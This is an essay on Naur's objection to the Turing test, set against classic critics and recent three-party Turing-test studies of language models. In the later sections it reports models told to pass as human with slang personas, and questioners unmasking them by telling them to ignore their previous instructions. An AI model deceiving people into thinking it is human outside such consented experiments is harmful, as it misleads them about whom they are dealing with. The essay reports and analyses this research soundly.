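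Artificial neural networks, including those behind today's language models, also learn by changing weights, the stored numbers that set the strength of connections between units. The usual rule differs from Naur's because it adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output, but researchers had been training networks by changing weights for decades when he gave his lecture. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, whereas a person's synapses keep changing with use. Naur could point to this difference, but developers choose to fix the weights, and nothing about computers requires it.

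Turing had already dealt with the similar puzzle of how a machine can learn if fixed rules completely determine what it does. He answered that the rules that change in learning are less pretentious and hold only for a time, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the formula above, learning changes *w* without changing the rule.

James doesn't support Naur here either, because he found plasticity in lifeless things too. A lock works better after some use, paper folds more easily along an old crease, and an iron bar can become magnetic. The Manchester computer of 1950 stored part of its data on magnetic tracks. A number stored across many spots on such a track can change in small steps, which answers an objection Naur might have made, that each spot flips between two states while James's plastic structures yield gradually.

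A better answer to Lemire would be that a model is not the thing it models. Naur did not say this in the lecture, but his early work contains an example. He programmed the EDSAC to calculate the motions of minor planets, which does not show that planets are computers. Harnad makes the same point with a simulated aeroplane, which doesn't fly. If thinking is like flying, a computer could simulate every change in a person's synapses without thinking.

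This defends Naur's claim that computers and nervous systems are different kinds of thing, but it doesn't show that no computer could think. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, even though a simulated plane doesn't fly. To show that thinking is more like flying than like adding, Naur would have to explain why activity in nerve tissue involves experience when the same pattern in a computer would not. His theory locates experience in the nodes connected with the senses but doesn't explain why it happens there, so it gives no reason why experience couldn't happen in a machine.

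### Choosing between theories

Meyer (2012), in *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism*, considers Naur's attack on artificial intelligence unrivalled. But he objects that Naur's standard for science, coherent description, gives scientists no rational way to choose between competing theories. To remedy this, he recommends the approach of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged research programmes by how they develop over time compared with their rivals. Among other projects, he suggests comparing Naur's synapse model with the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that memory depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, but he does not carry out the comparison.

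This criticism of the Synapse-State Theory is only partly fair, because Naur did make testable claims. He suggested, for instance, that an attention synapse probably needs 20 or 30 seconds to recover after acting. If so, we should have trouble returning our attention to the same thing any sooner. Yet most people can switch their attention between two pictures every few seconds, and Naur himself describes attention as jumping back and forth on a scale of about one second. He offered the recovery time only as a guess and could have changed it. But he reports no experiments on the theory, and by his own account its physiological basis is what scientists had established by around 1910.

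The artificial neural network is the obvious rival for the kind of comparison Meyer wants. It also relies on connections that change in strength, and researchers can build one, train it and test what it can do.

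## The evidence of imitation: thought experiments and games actually played

Artificial neural networks have also played the imitation game, and some have won it. Naur had no such results in 1986 and offered no example of something that imitates a thinker well without thinking. Other critics of the test have offered several, beginning with imaginary ones.

### Imitators without understanding

The American philosopher Keith Gunderson published a parody of the game in 1964. A questioner puts a toe through an opening in a wall and judges from how someone steps on it whether that person is a man or a woman. Someone then replaces one player with a box of rocks and an electric eye, which drops a rock whenever the toe appears. Even if the questioner guesses wrong as often as before, nobody would conclude that the rock box has a person's abilities. Gunderson also thought that a single kind of success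 was too narrow a basis for saying that something thinks. According to Graham Oppy and David Dowe's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust.

Oppy and Dowe reply that conversation, unlike sucking up dust, takes memory, some arithmetic, a grasp of the rules of games and much else, so a machine that was very good at it would be good at many other things. This answers the salesman example but not the rock box example, since a machine could produce a wide range of results without thinking. Naur could agree with Gunderson that the same results may have very different origins. But Gunderson wanted evidence of a wider range of abilities, and abilities are still things that somebody or something can do.

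John Searle, another American philosopher, imagined himself in the place of the machine. In his Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, he sits in a room with a book of English rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. The rules are the program, and a computer running it has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

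Many defenders of thinking machines answer that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, might understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word of Chinese. His reply isn't decisive, because his ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that nothing in his head understands it. But the defenders still have to give a reason to believe that something in his head does understand it.

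Like Naur, Searle relies on what understanding is like for the person who has it, and he thinks that minds depend on what brains in particular can do. But James's first fact doesn't help with Searle's example, because thinking certainly goes on in the room. Searle is thinking about the rules, but not about the subject of the questions.

Oppy and Dowe point out that one could accept Searle's argument and still keep Turing's test if no computer could ever win. The test would then never be wrong about a computer. But computers have now won, at least in short games, so anyone who accepts Searle's argument has to give up the test.

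The philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that only looks up stored replies. Its programmers have worked out a sensible answer to everything a questioner might type at every stage of a conversation. Block thought such a machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, however well it talked.

The table grows exponentially with the number of turns. Suppose the questioner can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn. The machine needs 1,000 replies for the first turn and a million for the second, one for each pair of remarks, because a good reply depends on what came before. For turn *n* it needs 1,000<sup>*n*</sup> replies, which is 10<sup>30</sup> at the tenth turn and 10<sup>81</sup> at the twenty-seventh, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10<sup>80</sup>). Real questioners have far more than 1,000 remarks to choose from. The computer scientist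 Drew McDermott, whom Oppy and Dowe cite, calculated that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10<sup>22,278</sup> entries.

Nobody could build Block's machine, so it does little to weaken the claim that winning is good evidence of thinking in the actual world. It does refute the claim that winning logically guarantees thought, unless one accepts that looking up replies is a modest form of intelligence. Oppy and Dowe also see a gap in the defence, because ruling out one way of talking without thinking doesn't rule out every other way.

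Block and Naur both want to know how the replies come about, but they would disagree about what to look for. Block found nothing in the concept of intelligence that excludes digital working parts, so he would count a computer as intelligent if it processed information in the right way. Naur would not consider even that computer intelligent.

### Associations and tacit skill

French argued in 1990 that the test was too hard. He proposed questions that draw on what he called subcognition, the associations below deliberate thought. He would ask whether "Flugblogs" is a good name for a breakfast cereal, whether "Flugly" suits a teddy bear, and how pens rate as weapons compared with grand pianos as wheelbarrows. French expected people from the same culture to give similar answers, and thought it practically impossible to give a machine the associations behind them. A machine could therefore be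 intelligent in its own way and still lose. He accepted that winning would show intelligence, but didn't expect a machine to win without humanlike experience.

French comes closer than the others to James's picture of thinking, in which association brings one thing after another out of the fringe. But he used associations to tell machines from people, so he still treated the imitation game as a working test. Oppy and Dowe doubt that his questions would work so well. One of them thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear, because it sounds like "fugly", a word from their college days. Oppy and Dowe also ask why a machine that learns could not pick up such associations as a child does. Language models have made this reply much stronger, because they learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who have these associations.

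Donald Michie, whose book Naur had reviewed in 1985, made the related point in 1993 that people do a lot of thinking they cannot put into words. Asked for the plurals of the invented words "platch", "snorp" and "brell", English speakers pronounce three different endings without hesitation, but few can state the rule. A machine programmed with the rule could state it, and might reveal that it was a machine by explaining more than most people can.

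This is very close to Naur's view that programmers recognise similarities without criteria that anyone could write down. But a skill can show in what people type even if they can't describe it, so the questioner only has to ask for the plurals. Michie, who had spent much of his career on machines that learn from examples, treated unspoken thought as something designers of machines and tests had to deal with, while Naur took it as a reason to stop describing people in terms of rules.

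### Naur's place among the critics

All five critics keep some form of Turing's question, asking whether a machine thinks, understands or is intelligent, and dispute what we could conclude from its success or failure in the game. Naur instead disputes the notion of thinking behind the question.

Two other writers also object to how Turing treats thinking. Harnad accuses him of equivocating at the start by replacing thinking, which is an internal state, with doing, which we can observe. This is nearly the reverse of Naur's charge, since on Naur's reading Turing already took thinking to be something done and had nothing to replace. Harnad's version fits Turing's paper better, because Turing openly replaced one question with another. The Dutch philosopher Martin Stokhof, in a blog post titled *Human thought and the Turing test*, objects that the test treats thinking as an activity separate from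 action, emotion and intuition. He compares this to a program that issues instructions and a machine that executes them. James would have recognised the complaint, but it concerns the separation of thinking from these other things, not whether thinking has a doer.

Naur is rarely mentioned in this debate. Oppy and Dowe's bibliography lists about a hundred works, but not "Thinking and Turing's Test". They sort opinions by how strongly winning the game supports the claim that the player is intelligent, from guaranteeing it logically to making it more probable. Someone who rejects the notion of thinking behind the question doesn't fit anywhere on that scale. This may partly explain the omission, though the essay was also easy to miss because it appeared in a little-read journal of numerical mathematics.

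### The first Loebner competition

On 8 November 1991 the Computer Museum in Boston held what its organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded the prize for the contest. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the event, at which Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program could succeed in open conversation, so they limited conversation with each participant to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile".

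The organizers had planned for six programs and four people, but the rented computers broke down and only two people took part. Ten judges from the general public talked to each of the eight participants for about seven minutes. Each judge then ranked the participants from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people.

On average, the judges ranked both people above all the programs. But five of the ten judged the winning program human, and in all, the judges mistook a program for a person in eight of their 60 verdicts on programs. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about him.

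The winner, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic. His program often just repeated the judge's words with the pronouns changed, and any nonsense it produced could pass for whimsy. Shieber calls this "PARRY's finesse", after a program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its interviews could not tell them from interviews with real patients, because paranoid patients also give evasive and irrelevant answers. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing a model of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

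These were actual machines that passed for people, though nobody had any reason to believe they were thinking. They would have given Naur good evidence against a careless version of the test, but they are weaker evidence against Turing's own game, in which the questioner may ask about anything and set traps. The breakdown also inflated the number of mistakes. The organisers had told the judges that at least two participants were human, so with only two people present, any judge who mistook a person for a computer also had to mistake a computer for a person.

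### Language models as players

The recent games are much harder to dismiss. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an early one that drew more than 1.5 million players. Each player chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and then guessed which it was. Players were right in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of those against a model. But when each game has only one partner, a suspicious player can call every partner a machine.

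In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026, results first released in 2025) had each questioner type to a person and a machine side by side on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the questioner had to say which of the two was human. The players, 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online, took turns as questioner and witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

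Some models received a short instruction to convince the questioner that they were human, and information about the game and recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the questioners could spot a weak machine. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new players, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes, and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model.

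| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Questioners correctly identified the human in only 27 per cent of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona, so they chose the machine more often than the person. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Turing had predicted that they would be right in up to 70 per cent of games.

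The questioners rarely behaved as Turing imagined. Only 12 per cent of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, and Jones and Bergen attributed this to the many descriptions of things like love and wind in the models' training data. The questioners did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Michie had expected machines to give themselves away by being too articulate, and they can also do so by knowing too much.

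Bergen concludes, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. More exactly, it measures how well a witness fits the questioner's idea of a human being. The effect of the persona supports him: GPT-4.5 doubled its score when it received instructions about character and slang. Those instructions probably didn't change whether GPT-4.5 thinks, so a large part of the score depends on something other than thinking. The high score still isn't worthless, since a thinking person can also be bad at impersonation until someone explains what to do.

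Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish. In a test in May 2026, they let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and were wrong more often than right when they did. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass, but the sample is small enough that the result is also compatible with judges who would be right about two times in three in the long run.

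They also mention an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French would have expected this, but it is hard to reconcile with the San Diego results, where questions about experience did poorly. Perhaps climbers know better which answers to distrust. Speech is harder to imitate than typing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English speech system human 37.8 per cent of the time, against 86.7 per cent for human speakers. Turing deliberately excluded the voice from his game, so this result doesn't affect whether machines have won it.

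### The dispute over a pass

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2026) thinks people disagree about language models partly because they judge them in different ways. A credulous judge has an ordinary conversation, notices nothing odd and treats the model as intelligent. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for particular abilities. In Rapaport's view, models have convinced the credulous public but not the experts.

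He listed 18 things that an incredulous judge should look for, including plans and initiative, memory of earlier conversations, a model of the world and a concern for truth. He found the models of the time lacking in many of them, but warned that their abilities were advancing almost daily. Parts of the list are out of date, since agents built on language models now make plans and carry them out over long tasks.

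Rapaport also holds that a judge should go by the output and needn't know how it was produced. He notes that "firing neurons" and "writing an essay" may both be true descriptions of what he is doing, and thinks that describing a model as predicting the next word likewise leaves out what it does by predicting. Naur could not fully answer this by saying that a model only predicts words, since his own theory describes a person naming the year of Mozart's birth as excitation crossing synapses.

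In Naur's 1985 account of understanding, a good programmer can justify each part of a program. Rapaport uses an example to point out that a model may offer a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer, and he adds that people may do the same. If so, justifications are weaker evidence of understanding than Naur assumed, for programmers as well as machines.

Rapaport and Naur disagree mainly about conscious experience. Rapaport leaves it out of what he means by intelligence, at least for now, whereas Naur, following James, used "thinking" to mean a stream of experienced thoughts and feelings. Naur could therefore still ask whether a model was thinking, even if it satisfied every item on Rapaport's list and convinced the most skeptical judge.

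### Why the score cannot settle it

Few people believe that ELIZA thinks, yet it won 23 per cent of its five-minute games in Jones and Bergen's study. A person playing against another person would win half the time on average. By Bayes' theorem, these two rates imply that a single win only about doubles the odds that the winner thinks. Many games are more informative, because a machine as crude as ELIZA would practically never win 185 of 254, as GPT-4.5 did with its persona.

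But that only rules out crude machines. To draw a stronger conclusion, we would need to know how often a language model would win if it did no thinking. Someone who believes that predicting words involves no thinking will say 73 per cent of the time, as GPT-4.5 did, while someone who believes that nothing could predict words so well without thinking will say hardly ever. Both accept the same results, and more games would not bring them closer to agreement.

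Game results can do even less to settle Naur's claim about the notion of thinking. If machines won every game, he could say that they had performed well and that thinking is not a performance. Losing every game wouldn't prove him right either, since even Turing allowed that a thinking machine might lose.

Naur is criticizing a definition, so it is a strength that his objection doesn't depend on how machines perform in the test. If someone defined health as a normal temperature, we could object without taking anyone's temperature, and no reading would refute us. Naur's objection also never assumed that machines were bad at conversation, so their success since then doesn't count against it. French did bet on machines being bad at it, and the recent results make that bet look much worse, although few of the questioners seem to have tried questions like his.

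Naur's argument lets no amount of good conversation count in a machine's favour. This is a weakness when he goes on to conclude that artificial intelligence is impossible, because a claim about what machines can be needs evidence. He needed to name another observation that could count, but the only candidate he offered, plasticity, does not rule computers out.
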